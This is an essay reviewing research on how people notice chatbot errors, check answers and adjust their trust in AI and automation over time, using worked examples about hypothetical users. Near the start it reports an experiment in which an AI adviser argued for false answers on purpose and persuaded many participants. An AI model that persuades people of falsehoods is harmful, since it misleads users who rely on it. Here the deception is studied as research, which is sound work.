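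How far the results apply to everyday use is uncertain. Participants got only about half of the puzzles right on their own, whereas many people would recognise a wrong date or a miscounted list. They were not allowed to look anything up and earned nothing extra for correct answers. The adviser also argued for falsehoods on purpose. In experiment 3, these conversations persuaded 42% of participants, compared with 17% for a one-line hint with no reasons. These conditions probably made errors harder to spot than they usually are. But the feedback was immediate and certain, which real feedback rarely is. Each participant had five short conversations in one sitting, while a regular user has hundreds over months, and the first three experiments recruited students at a single American university. The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people follow bad advice in everyday use. The contrast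 between learning with and without feedback is better supported, because it appeared both between experiments 1 and 2 and within experiment 3.

### Doubting, checking and relying

A person who follows a wrong answer may never have doubted it, may have doubted it but not checked, or may have checked and missed the mistake. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) separate these cases in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on advice from AI systems such as customer-service chatbots. They define scepticism as recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or need checking, and verification as checking it against another source. They treat both as separate from reliance, and they distinguish attempted from successful verification.

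Most experiments record only the end of this process, when people rely on the AI's answer or don't. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, nearly all measure reliance, while six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Reliance alone doesn't show whether people noticed an error. That matters for learning, because someone who noticed an error and used the answer anyway may still be more careful next time, while someone who never noticed has nothing to remember. One study in the review, by Liu and colleagues, recorded more of the process by logging the actions of 77 people who used a language model with plausible errors planted in its answers. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information despite hesitating over it.

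Features of an answer can make people more or less likely to doubt it. According to the review, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In a trial with medical students, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on whether they took its diagnostic advice. The warning appears whether an answer is right or wrong, so users can't use it to tell which answers to doubt.

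Checking can also fail because the sources don't settle the matter. Asked when Bob Marley's former home became a museum, Google's AI Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. Two of the three pages it cited did not contain the date, and the third, on Wikipedia, gave two contradictory years, according to razomua.media. A user who followed every link would have had reason to doubt the answer but no proof that it was wrong. Such cases may be getting more common. The Decoder reports that the share of correct AI Overviews that users could not confirm from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56% between Oumi's two rounds, even as accuracy improved. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on the links.

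Some users report checking much more carefully. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, two thirds of whom used chatbots daily. About 67% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. When asked which kinds of output they always check, 68% chose facts, 52% numbers, 48% output for work and 37% creative ideas. Only 8.5% said they rarely check anything.

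Pyae found no detectable link between how much people trust chatbots and how much they check them (a correlation of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17). The result rules out a moderate or strong link, but not a weak one. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same rating to every item, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Some respondents described checking as a habit, like proofreading. One wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot if they had given it all the necessary data, but always checked the response anyway.

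The sample limits what the survey can show about people like Ruth. Pyae recruited volunteers from technology-oriented online communities, and most were students in computing or engineering. They reported their own habits, and people may overstate how careful they are. The survey also measured trust with a single statement about chatbots' answers in general, so O'Neill's objection to polls about doctors applies here too, and the survey could have missed a link within particular tasks.

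### Which errors come to light

Users most easily notice errors that stop them from getting on with a task. If a chatbot writes a program that doesn't run, the computer displays an error message within seconds. If the program runs but calculates the wrong tax, the error may go unnoticed for years. A user who is given the wrong film time finds out at the cinema. Users also notice some errors because the answer contradicts itself or because they happen to know better.

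Users' own knowledge gives them limited protection against AI errors. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. In their experiments, participants who had the right answer were harder to mislead when they were more confident, but the AI still persuaded an estimated 60% of those who were 90% sure, compared with 82% of those who were 50% sure. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were also harder to mislead, but those who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were not.

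Confident users also mistake correct answers for errors. When participants were at least 90% sure of an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time, though the researchers had chosen questions that people find difficult. If Ruth is confidently wrong, a correct reply from the chatbot looks like a mistake to her, and she may trust the chatbot less.

Many errors are invisible because they are omissions. Full Fact found that chatbots sometimes presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A reader in Wales who gets the English rule sees an answer that looks complete and sensible. Misattributed news is equally hard to spot unless the reader opens the original article, so readers would probably miss many of the errors that the EBU study counted as significant.

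Whether users notice an error can also depend on what they do because of it. The consumer organisation Which? found that Copilot wrongly told users that they are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. The airline will correct a traveller who acts on this, although the traveller may blame the airline instead of the chatbot. ChatGPT said that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area, which is untrue for people who don't need a visa. A traveller who believes this buys the insurance and crosses the border without trouble, so the answer still seems correct. Users can also discover an error too late. In the voting study, Claude gave registration deadlines for a district in Michigan that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have discovered the error only after losing the chance to register.

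The errors Ruth notices are therefore a biased sample of those she meets. Suppose the four tasks and the chatbot's hypothetical accuracy rates are the same as before, and she notices 90% of wrong film dates but only 5% of wrong answers about drug interactions.

| Task | Real error rate | Share of errors Ruth notices | Error rate she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film release dates | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
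| Summaries of news articles | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| Clauses in a tenancy contract | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Drug interactions | 38% | 5% | 1.9% |

To Ruth, the chatbot looks about as reliable on drugs as on films, and worst at summarising the news. Drug answers account for almost half of all the errors but fewer than one in five of those she notices. If she uses the chatbot equally often for each task, 20% of its answers contain errors, but she notices errors in only 2.7%. Even if she remembered every error she noticed and reasoned perfectly, she would rank the tasks wrongly. The same bias affects research that relies on users' accounts, such as German-speaking users' descriptions of the hallucinations they had encountered, because people can describe only the errors they noticed. It also helps to explain Gell-Mann amnesia, because an expert notices few of the errors outside her own field.

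Missed errors distort a user's estimate of the error rate most when the user has noticed no errors at all. The upper bound of 1.5% after 200 error-free answers assumed that Ruth had checked every answer. If she merely noticed no errors in 200 answers about drugs, the 1.5% limits only the rate of errors she would have noticed. She notices one in 20 of these errors, so the real rate could be as high as 30%.

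Ruth could correct for this if she knew what share of errors she misses, but she can't count errors she never noticed. She can estimate that share only by checking some answers that look fine. Checking every figure, whether or not they trust it, as Pyae's respondents described, therefore helps people do more than prevent errors. They also find convincing mistakes, which people who check only when suspicious mostly miss, and get a fairer idea of how often the chatbot's figures are wrong. They learn much less about kinds of answers that they seldom check or that no source at hand can settle.

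## What do people learn from repeated small failures?

When Ruth does notice that the chatbot gave her a wrong date, she may trust it less, stop asking it about films, start checking its answers or carry on as before. Psychologists and engineers have studied how people tend to respond. Most of their experiments use one system and one kind of task, so they can show what Ruth learns about relying on the chatbot for film dates, but not whether she applies that lesson when she asks about the painkiller.

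### One failure outweighs several successes

In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in it after every trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply when one failed. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured the size of such rises and drops. They showed 75 people a series of pictures, then asked them which picture in each of 40 pairs they had seen before. For each pair, participants chose, received advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

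| Participant's first choice | Aid's advice | Participant's final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust two to four times as much as good advice raised it. An ideal learner would show this asymmetry too, although researchers often describe it as a bias. If Ruth estimates from *n* answers that the chatbot is right with probability *m*, one more correct answer raises her estimate by (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1), and one more error lowers it by *m*/(*n* + 1). An error should therefore change her estimate *m*/(1 − *m*) times as much as a correct answer, which is 4 times as much if she thinks the chatbot is 80% accurate and 19 times if she thinks it is 95% accurate. By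 this standard, Yang's participants reacted to errors about as strongly as they should have, or slightly less. The comparison is rough because a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy.

Over 40 trials, these steps led participants to trust the more accurate aids more. Average trust ended at 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. In Lee and See's terms, the participants' trust had good resolution. But they got feedback on every trial, which everyday users seldom get.

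*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) studied both how people felt after a failure and what they did. The researchers trained 88 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Whenever something broke, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, and the students could inspect tank levels, flow rates and graphs before accepting it. They had been warned that the aid was not perfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Every student later received a wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones, and the experiment ended once they had followed or rejected it.

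The early failure cut trust sharply, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. An ideal learner who had expected the aid to be right about 95% of the time would need the same number. A second failure lowered trust less than the first, which also makes sense, since by then the students had more evidence to weigh against it.

The students kept checking even after their trust had recovered. Over the long sessions, those who had seen an early failure inspected 97.4% of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Of the 44 students who had seen an early failure, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The numbers are small, but they support the optimistic view, since one failure left people more careful for the rest of the session.

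Ruth's circumstances are less favourable than the students'. The students had spent hours learning to diagnose faults themselves, and a red light stayed on whenever they ordered the wrong repair. The longest sessions lasted about two hours. The final error was the same kind as the early one, so they didn't have to apply the lesson to anything new.

### When an error does no harm

The last rows of Yang's table suggest that an aid's mistake lowers trust less when it has minor consequences. In two of the situations, participants first chose the right picture and the aid then advised the wrong one. Their trust fell by 5.0 points if they followed the aid and got the answer wrong, but by only 3.7 if they kept their own answer. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases, so an ideal learner would have lowered their estimate of its accuracy equally. Judging a decision, or here a piece of advice,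 by how it turned out is what psychologists call *outcome bias*.

This finding implies that people learn little from everyday errors. Such errors are the safest to learn from because they do little harm, but people would take them least seriously for the same reason. If Ruth sees the right date on the cinema's website before she leaves home, the chatbot's mistake does her almost no harm, and she forgives it more readily than if she had stood outside a closed cinema.

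It is less clear how weak the lessons from harmless errors are. In the experiment, a harmless error still lowered trust about three quarters as much as a harmful one, and far more than a success raised it. Participants in the harmful case had given up a right answer because of the aid, so part of the larger drop may reflect annoyance at being misled. "Harm" also meant one wrong answer in a memory test with a bonus of at most $5, so the experiment can't show how the loss of trust after a wasted minute would compare with the loss after a stay in hospital. Evidence on severity also conflicts. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), Renier and colleagues found in 2021 that people are quicker to lose trust in algorithms after errors, however serious the errors are.

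The table suggests another reason why film dates teach little. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's mistake, but by 1.2 points when the participant already had the right answer. People therefore learn least about a system's strengths from questions they could have answered themselves.

### Do people give up on a system that errs?

If small errors made Ruth abandon the chatbot, they would teach underreliance. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found something close to this with statistical models. In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers and forecast how well past applicants had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay for forecasting the next ten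 applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's.

The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet participants who had watched it forecast were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same happened when they chose between the model and another person, and when the task was to rank US states by air passengers. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model beat the human, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce the number who chose the human. Dietvorst and colleagues named this reaction algorithm aversion.

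The model's forecasts missed by about 23 percentiles on average, so participants who had expected near-perfect predictions were right to lose confidence in it. Those who had seen the model perform rated their confidence in it and in the human about equally, but most of them then made the mistake of picking the human, whose forecasts were worse. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about films and relies on a friend's memory may also be switching to a less accurate source.

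Later experiments found narrower effects. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, noted that most earlier work looked at a single decision. They had 87 people in the UK forecast river levels over ten rounds, with advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or an expert. The first piece of advice was so bad that following it cost 30% of the participant's money in the game, and the rest was good. After the bad advice, participants did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and their use of the algorithm's advice then grew faster than their use of the expert's. The sample was small, and participants could see the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, which may have helped them treat the first forecast as a fluke.

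How much people rely on a system also depends on whether they think it can improve. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Watch Me Improve*, found that people relied differently on human and algorithmic advisers when they were familiar with them and had seen them err, but the difference disappeared when the adviser demonstrably learned. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports five studies with 1,167 participants, found that people used algorithms more when they carried a "learning" label. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, also found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

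Chatbots have both features. Their makers keep releasing new versions, and users can edit, question or ignore any answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people also agreed with an AI adviser more than with a human one from the start. A few wrong film dates therefore seem less likely to cause lasting aversion than the 2015 result suggests. But believing that the system improves can lead people to excuse its errors too quickly, because the makers sometimes haven't fixed them.

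### Why practice does not cure complacency

When a system usually works, people check it less. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found in their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), that this complacency arises mainly when people have other tasks competing for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it.

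People may check a system less the longer they work with it, even though they also see more of its failures. Reichenbach and colleagues describe how this can happen. Each correct result raises trust a little, and the person puts slightly less effort into checking. If nothing bad follows, saving effort encourages the person to check even less. The more reliable the system, the longer this can go on before a failure interrupts it. With a chatbot, it can continue even through failures, because a wrong answer that nobody notices has no visible consequence and so encourages less checking just as a correct one does.

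Their data only partly fit this account. Among students who had not seen an early failure, 6 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, compared with 3 of 22 after twenty. A longer run of correct diagnoses didn't make students measurably more careless, though a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups this small.

The same experiment shows that checking can become an empty routine. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those 5 could not recall the readings correctly, including three who remembered a low nitrogen flow as normal. Ruth could similarly open the page a chatbot cites, glance at it and close it. She would count the answer as checked and, if it was wrong, still record it as a success for the chatbot.

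### Experience makes rare losses look smaller

Most errors in everyday use are harmless, but a few are serious. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested how well people learn about such risks in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They asked 100 students at the Technion in Israel to choose between two options. Half read the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one for real money.

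One of the six problems closely resembles deciding whether to check an answer. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss corresponds to checking (*c* = 3), and the gamble to skipping the check (*L* = 32). The threshold *c*/*L* is 9.4%, just below the 10% risk, so checking is slightly better on average. Among students who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned from the buttons.

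The main reason is that people stop too soon. The median student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or roughly seven times per button. A result that comes up 10% of the time has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Over all six problems, 78% of the students saw the rare result less often than its probability implied. If an AI made a harmful error in one answer out of 100, about 60% of users would see none in their first 50 answers, and they would have good reason to think it safer than it is.

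Researchers disagree about whether sampling error fully explains why people give rare events too little weight. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) describe Fox and Hadar's objection that people correctly weigh what they have seen but have seen too little. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for sampling error. If sampling error is the whole explanation, published error rates or a much longer record would correct Ruth's view. But she could remember the one answer that cost her money and still behave as though it would not happen again if people also discount rare losses they have seen.

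People apply the same preference to their advisers. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies in which 1,351 participants repeatedly chose between lotteries whose odds they did not know. Some advice favoured the lottery with the higher average payout, and some favoured the lottery that paid better most of the time. Participants came to prefer the adviser who recommended what was better most of the time, whether it was a person or an algorithm. Ruth would likewise come to prefer a chatbot that saves her ten minutes on nearly every question but occasionally costs her hundreds of pounds, even if she would be better off without it.

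### Near misses and lucky escapes

Sometimes a person acts on a wrong answer and nothing bad happens. Ruth might follow bad advice about taking two medicines together and feel fine. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped avert a failure, and argue that organisations learn little from them because they count them as successes. In one of their studies, students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space mission about as highly when the mission had escaped failure by luck as when it had simply succeeded, and much higher than when it had failed. In another experiment, two groups received the same data on the risk of failure, but the group that also read about earlier near misses felt safer and took more risks.

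Outcome bias can have a worse effect after a near miss. In Yang's experiment, an error that caused no harm still lowered trust, though by less than it should have. A near miss can leave people more confident than before, because they take their escape as evidence that the danger was small.

People don't have to interpret near misses this way. According to the abstract of a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, 2015), the problem arises when people see near misses as disasters that did not occur. When they see them as disasters that almost happened, they become more careful. After catching a wrong date by looking at the cinema's website, Ruth could think "I always spot these" and be more confident about the next answer, or think "I only spotted that because I happened to look" and check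 it. A count of the errors people have noticed doesn't show which of these conclusions they drew.

### Bad experiences that nobody corrects

Mark Twain observed that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on one, hot or cold. The organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March built on this remark in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they gather no more evidence about the things they avoid. People who are too optimistic about something keep using it and will probably discover their mistake, but those who are too pessimistic stay away, so their opinion never changes.

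Suppose Omar stops asking a chatbot about train times after its first error. If it answers 95% of his questions correctly, he has a 40% chance of seeing an error within ten questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the error comes on his third question, he may believe for years that the chatbot is wrong a third of the time. A luckier user who gets thirty right answers before the same error thinks little of it. That user keeps asking questions and learning how accurate the chatbot is, while Omar has stopped.

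Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them* summarises research in which people trusted a machine more after following a recommendation that proved correct. When they decided not to act, they sometimes never saw whether the machine had been right, so their trust did not change.

Avoidance and checking look alike because both follow from distrust, but they have opposite effects on learning. A user who distrusts the chatbot on train times and looks up each answer collects evidence that would correct an overly harsh view, while a user who stops asking collects none. Unlike Ruth, who can stop using the chatbot, the students on the simulated spacecraft had to keep working with the aid, which probably explains part of their recovery in trust.

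In the other half of their argument, Denrell and March expected excessive optimism to correct itself, because people who keep using something eventually experience its failures. This is also less convincing for chatbots than for hot stoves, because people may not notice when a chatbot fails. Ruth might ask the chatbot drug questions for years and never learn which answers were wrong.

### Whose failure was it?

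People also pay less attention to failures that reflect on them. In five studies reported in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), the psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach asked 1,674 participants questions and then told them whether they were right. Each question had only two possible answers, so "wrong" revealed the correct one as clearly as "right" did, but a later test showed that participants learned less when told they were wrong. They learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, so the researchers concluded that failure threatens the ego and makes people stop paying attention.

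A wrong film date is the chatbot's failure, so Ruth's pride need not stop her from learning from it. It becomes partly her own failure if she believed it, told her friends and led them all to a closed cinema. That experience ought to teach her more, and Yang's results suggest that it would reduce her trust in the chatbot more. But she could learn two things from it, that the chatbot is unreliable about films and that she should have checked. She can accept the first and ignore the second by putting all the blame on the chatbot. No experiment described here has tested this directly. If this is right, the everyday errors with the worst consequences would lower people's trust more than they improved their checking.

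### Sitkin's case for small losses

Sim Sitkin, by contrast, argues that people learn more from small failures than from either success or disaster. Success gives people no reason to look for problems, so they become complacent. A disaster makes them defensive, and they focus on avoiding blame. A small failure draws attention to a problem while people can still examine it calmly.

Sitkin's conditions for learning from small failures include careful planning, an uncertain outcome, quick action and response, a familiar domain, and a modest scale. The scale can also be too small, because people may not bother with a trivial loss.

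The early failure in the spacecraft experiment met most of these conditions. The students knew the system, learned promptly from the warning light that something was wrong, and had to deal with it at once. They became more careful. A wrong film date meets fewer of the conditions, because Ruth wanted to see a film, not test the chatbot. Once she has the right date, she has no reason to ask why the chatbot got it wrong or what else it might get wrong for the same reason.

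Sitkin's argument and the evidence against it conflict less than they seem to. The research on outcome bias, near misses and tuning out describes how people respond to failures by default, while Sitkin described a strategy in which an organisation chooses its experiments and makes people study the results. Everyday chatbot errors are low-stakes, like the failures Sitkin recommended, but nobody plans them or makes users study them.

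### How fast people adapt when an AI gets worse

Chatbots change, so learning about them differs from learning about a steady system. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, Liu (2026) reanalysed older experiments to measure how people cope when an AI's quality drops. In one experiment, 100 people chose chess moves over 30 trials, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. For one group, the suggestions were good 80% of the time in the first 20 trials and 20% of the time in the last 10.

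In the ten trials before the change, this group's final choices were good 69.6% of the time. That fell to 20.8% in the next five trials, then rose to 32.8% in the last five. Accepting every suggestion after the change would have given a score of about 20%, so the group at first did no better than that. The moves they chose before seeing a suggestion did not show the same drop, so they could still play but were giving up good moves for bad advice.

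The gain of 12 percentage points between the last two sets of trials shows that people began to adapt within ten trials, though not by much. Liu also reports that only 4 of the 48 players included in this calculation (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their earlier level. That figure makes learning look slower than it was, because the earlier level depended on good advice. A player who had learned to ignore the AI completely might still have fallen short of it.

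In another of the reanalysed experiments, 244 people judged works of art with the help of an AI that was wrong in five of its 24 recommendations. The better participants did on those five, the worse they tended to do on the 19 where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). Much of their success against bad advice seems to have come from resisting advice in general.

A fall from 80% to 20% is also very easy to notice. If a new version of Ruth's chatbot made visible errors in 4% of answers instead of 2%, and she asked it five questions a day, she would see an error about every five days instead of every ten. She could easily take a month or more to suspect anything, and by then the company might have changed the model again.

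### As visible errors become rarer

Developers are most likely to fix the errors that users notice and complain about, so an update can make a chatbot look much more improved than it is. In the earlier example with four kinds of question, 20% of the chatbot's answers contained errors, but Ruth noticed errors in only 2.7%. Suppose an update removes nine tenths of the errors she notices and one tenth of those she misses. The real error rate falls only from 20% to about 16%, but the rate she sees falls tenfold, from 2.7% to 0.27%. She used to catch an error about once a week, and now she catches one every two and a half months.

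Her trust then has time to recover between errors. If she needed about 20 good answers to regain her trust after a mistake, as the students on the simulated spacecraft did, one visible error in every 37 answers would be too few to keep her wary for long. At one in 370, she would spend nearly all her time at full trust. The figure of 20 is only a guide, because it comes from a different machine and a single session. But any recovery that takes weeks instead of months would have the same effect.

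A rare error could in principle make up for this by being more memorable. Under the formula for the ideal learner, a single error counts for more the more reliable a system seems, and the students who had seen only correct diagnoses for two hours lost trust sharply at the first failure. But most of them caught that failure because they were still checking. People who have stopped checking will notice only errors that are obvious or cause trouble, and developers remove those first.

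New users may be affected most. Someone who started using a chatbot in 2023 probably saw it cite a book that didn't exist or keep giving the wrong year, and may still check its answers out of habit. Someone who starts with a much better chatbot may go months without seeing an error, like the students whose aid had never failed. Those students were about four times as likely to follow the aid when it was wrong.

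## Does trust learned on one task carry over to another?

Even if the wrong film date makes Ruth trust the chatbot a little less about films, she may not trust it any less when she asks about the painkiller. Researchers have studied how much a failure changes people's trust in other parts of the same machine, in the same AI on other tasks, and in other AIs. The change in trust usually carries over, but often weakly, and in one experiment a failure made people trust the rest of the system more.

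### From one part of a machine to another

When one automatic device in a cockpit or control room fails, operators may lose trust in that device alone (*component-specific trust*) or in the other devices as well (*system-wide trust*). In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, operators' trust was component-specific. One of the three subsystems sometimes failed, and trust in it could change without a matching change in trust in the other two.

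Keller and Rice (2009), in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, found the opposite. Participants flew a simulated drone while watching two gauges for faults, each with its own automatic aid. If one aid was unreliable, they treated the other as less reliable too, even when it made no errors.

Later experimenters added more reliable aids, because one faulty aid out of two is half of the system. Rice and Geels used four gauges in 2010, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight in 2013, with only one faulty aid among them. The faulty aid still lowered participants' trust in the others, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms had a stronger effect than missed faults, perhaps because people easily notice a false alarm but may never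 learn that an aid missed a fault.

Rice and colleagues then tested whether trust spreads in the same way when people only imagine a failure. They asked 94 Americans to picture a flight. Some read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and everyone rated their trust in the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the video screens. Another 120 people pictured a long drive in a rental car. Some read that the low-fuel light had come on although the tank was almost full, and everyone rated their trust in the light, the cruise control, the reversing camera, the power steering and the antilock brakes. In both studies, people who had read about a failure gave lower ratings.

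Rice and colleagues concluded that distrust had spread to the devices that still worked. However, their main statistical test averages trust across all five devices, including the faulty one. A lower average could therefore reflect less trust in working devices, such as the brakes, or only a large loss of trust in the faulty fuel light. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* provides clearer evidence from an earlier experiment with the same oxygen-mask story. In most cases, trust in the other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

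A broken fuel light may be a sensible reason to trust a rental car's brakes less, because a company that ignores the light may also neglect the brakes, and participants knew nothing else about the car. The drone pilots had less reason to let one faulty aid lower their trust in the others, because they could see how well each aid performed. As they saw more, the faulty aid should have affected their trust in the others less and less.

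Rice and colleagues found that how negatively people said they felt when automation fails predicted how much trust they lost in the working devices. None of the other personal characteristics measured, including age, income and knowledge of automation, predicted this loss. This is only a correlation, but if annoyance helps distrust spread, distrust will spread least from the errors that annoy people least. A wrong film date that Ruth corrects before leaving home is probably one of these errors.

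### When people keep the parts separate

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) tested whether people separate the parts of a system more easily when each part has its own voice. In a simulated smart home, 82 students set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the others had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 trials. During the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure.

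| | Trust before (0–100) | Trust after | Use before | Use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| One voice, other rooms | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four voices, other rooms | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

*Average trust in the automation, and the share of trials in which students used it. The figures for the other rooms are averages of three rooms.*

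Students who heard four voices lost trust only in the living-room assistant, while those who heard one voice also gained trust in the assistants in the other rooms. The difference in use between the two groups could be chance, but the difference in trust is unlikely to be. Lopez and colleagues count the one-voice result as system-wide trust because a failure in one room changed opinions of the rest. Earlier experiments, however, had mostly found that a bad part reduces trust in the good ones. Perhaps the living-room assistant made the others look better by comparison. Ruth might decide that the chatbot is bad at dates but good at everything else, and trust its medical answers more than before.

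The students with four voices judged the rooms separately, but their trust was not more appropriate. They rated the other three rooms at 42 out of 100, even though those rooms never failed. The students with one voice rated them more accurately. To judge whether trust is appropriate, researchers have to compare trust in each part with how well that part works, not only check whether a failure in one part affects opinions of another.

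Lopez and colleagues also discuss why some experiments find component-specific trust but most do not. More time with a system seems to help people judge its parts separately. Only three of the experiments lasted several days, including Lee and Moray's two, and they are among the few in which people did this. Most others gave beginners less than an hour. Pressure may also matter, since someone busy flying a drone has little attention left for judging each gauge on its own record, whereas the smart-home students could work at their own pace.

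One unreliable part of a system can lower people's trust in the reliable parts even when the parts look different. In a 2018 experiment by Kluck and colleagues, people supervised four drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape, and one unreliable drone still lowered their trust in the rest. In a 2016 study by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, feedback on each part's performance helped people tell the parts apart but did not stop the unreliable part from reducing trust in the reliable ones.

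A chatbot answers questions about films and painkillers in the same window, under the same name and in the same tone, which encourages users to form a single impression of it. Using it for months, usually without time pressure, should help them learn where it is weak. But unlike Walliser's participants, they rarely get feedback on each task.

### Three tasks for one AI

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested a situation closer to Ruth's. The researchers gave 240 American adults what looked like one AI assistant for three kinds of task: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. They had written its answers in advance to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each participant did all three tasks in random order, with ten trials of each.

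On every trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. They also gave an estimate before each task, when they had not yet seen the AI attempt it. Participants whose final estimate on one task was 10 points higher than others' began the next task with an estimate about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler statistical model.

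This does not yet show that participants applied a lesson from one task to another, because people who are more optimistic about AI give high estimates before and after every task. The AI's accuracy on the previous task provides a better test, because it depended on the random order of the tasks and not on participants' optimism. When the AI had been 10 points more accurate on the previous task, participants began the next with an estimate 0.9 points higher. This effect is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

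| What was 10 points higher on the previous task | Rise in the first estimate on the next task |
|---|---|
| The participant's final estimate | 3.0 points |
| The AI's actual accuracy | 0.9 points |
| The participant's final estimate, relative to their own average | 0.4 points (could be chance) |

The last row compares each person only with themselves, which also removes the effect of some people being more optimistic than others. The test is weak because each person supplied only two data points. It is also biased towards showing no carry-over. Someone who happens to start the second task with a high estimate will tend to finish it with a high one too. If their first estimate on the third task is then back to normal, the high final estimate appears to have led to a fall in their starting estimate.

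Experience therefore carried over, but only a little. The largest possible contrast, between an AI that had just been right 30% of the time and one that had been right 90% of the time, would change the first estimate on the next task by about 5 points. General attitudes mattered more. Participants rated their trust in automation on a five-point scale before they started, and each extra point went with first estimates that were 8.4 points higher.

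Participants also learned slowly within each task. Biswas and colleagues asked them in advance what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. The researchers used these replies to calculate how far each belief should move under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule implied. Part of this shortfall may be measurement error, because replies to hypothetical questions only roughly indicate how firmly people hold a belief, and such noise makes learning look slower than it is.

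Slow learning helps explain why actual accuracy had a smaller effect than participants' beliefs did, because people can carry over only what they have learned. If 10 points of actual accuracy moved their final estimates by 5 points, the 0.9-point effect would amount to 1.8 points for every 10 points of belief, about 60% of the headline figure of 3. Optimism could account for much of the rest.

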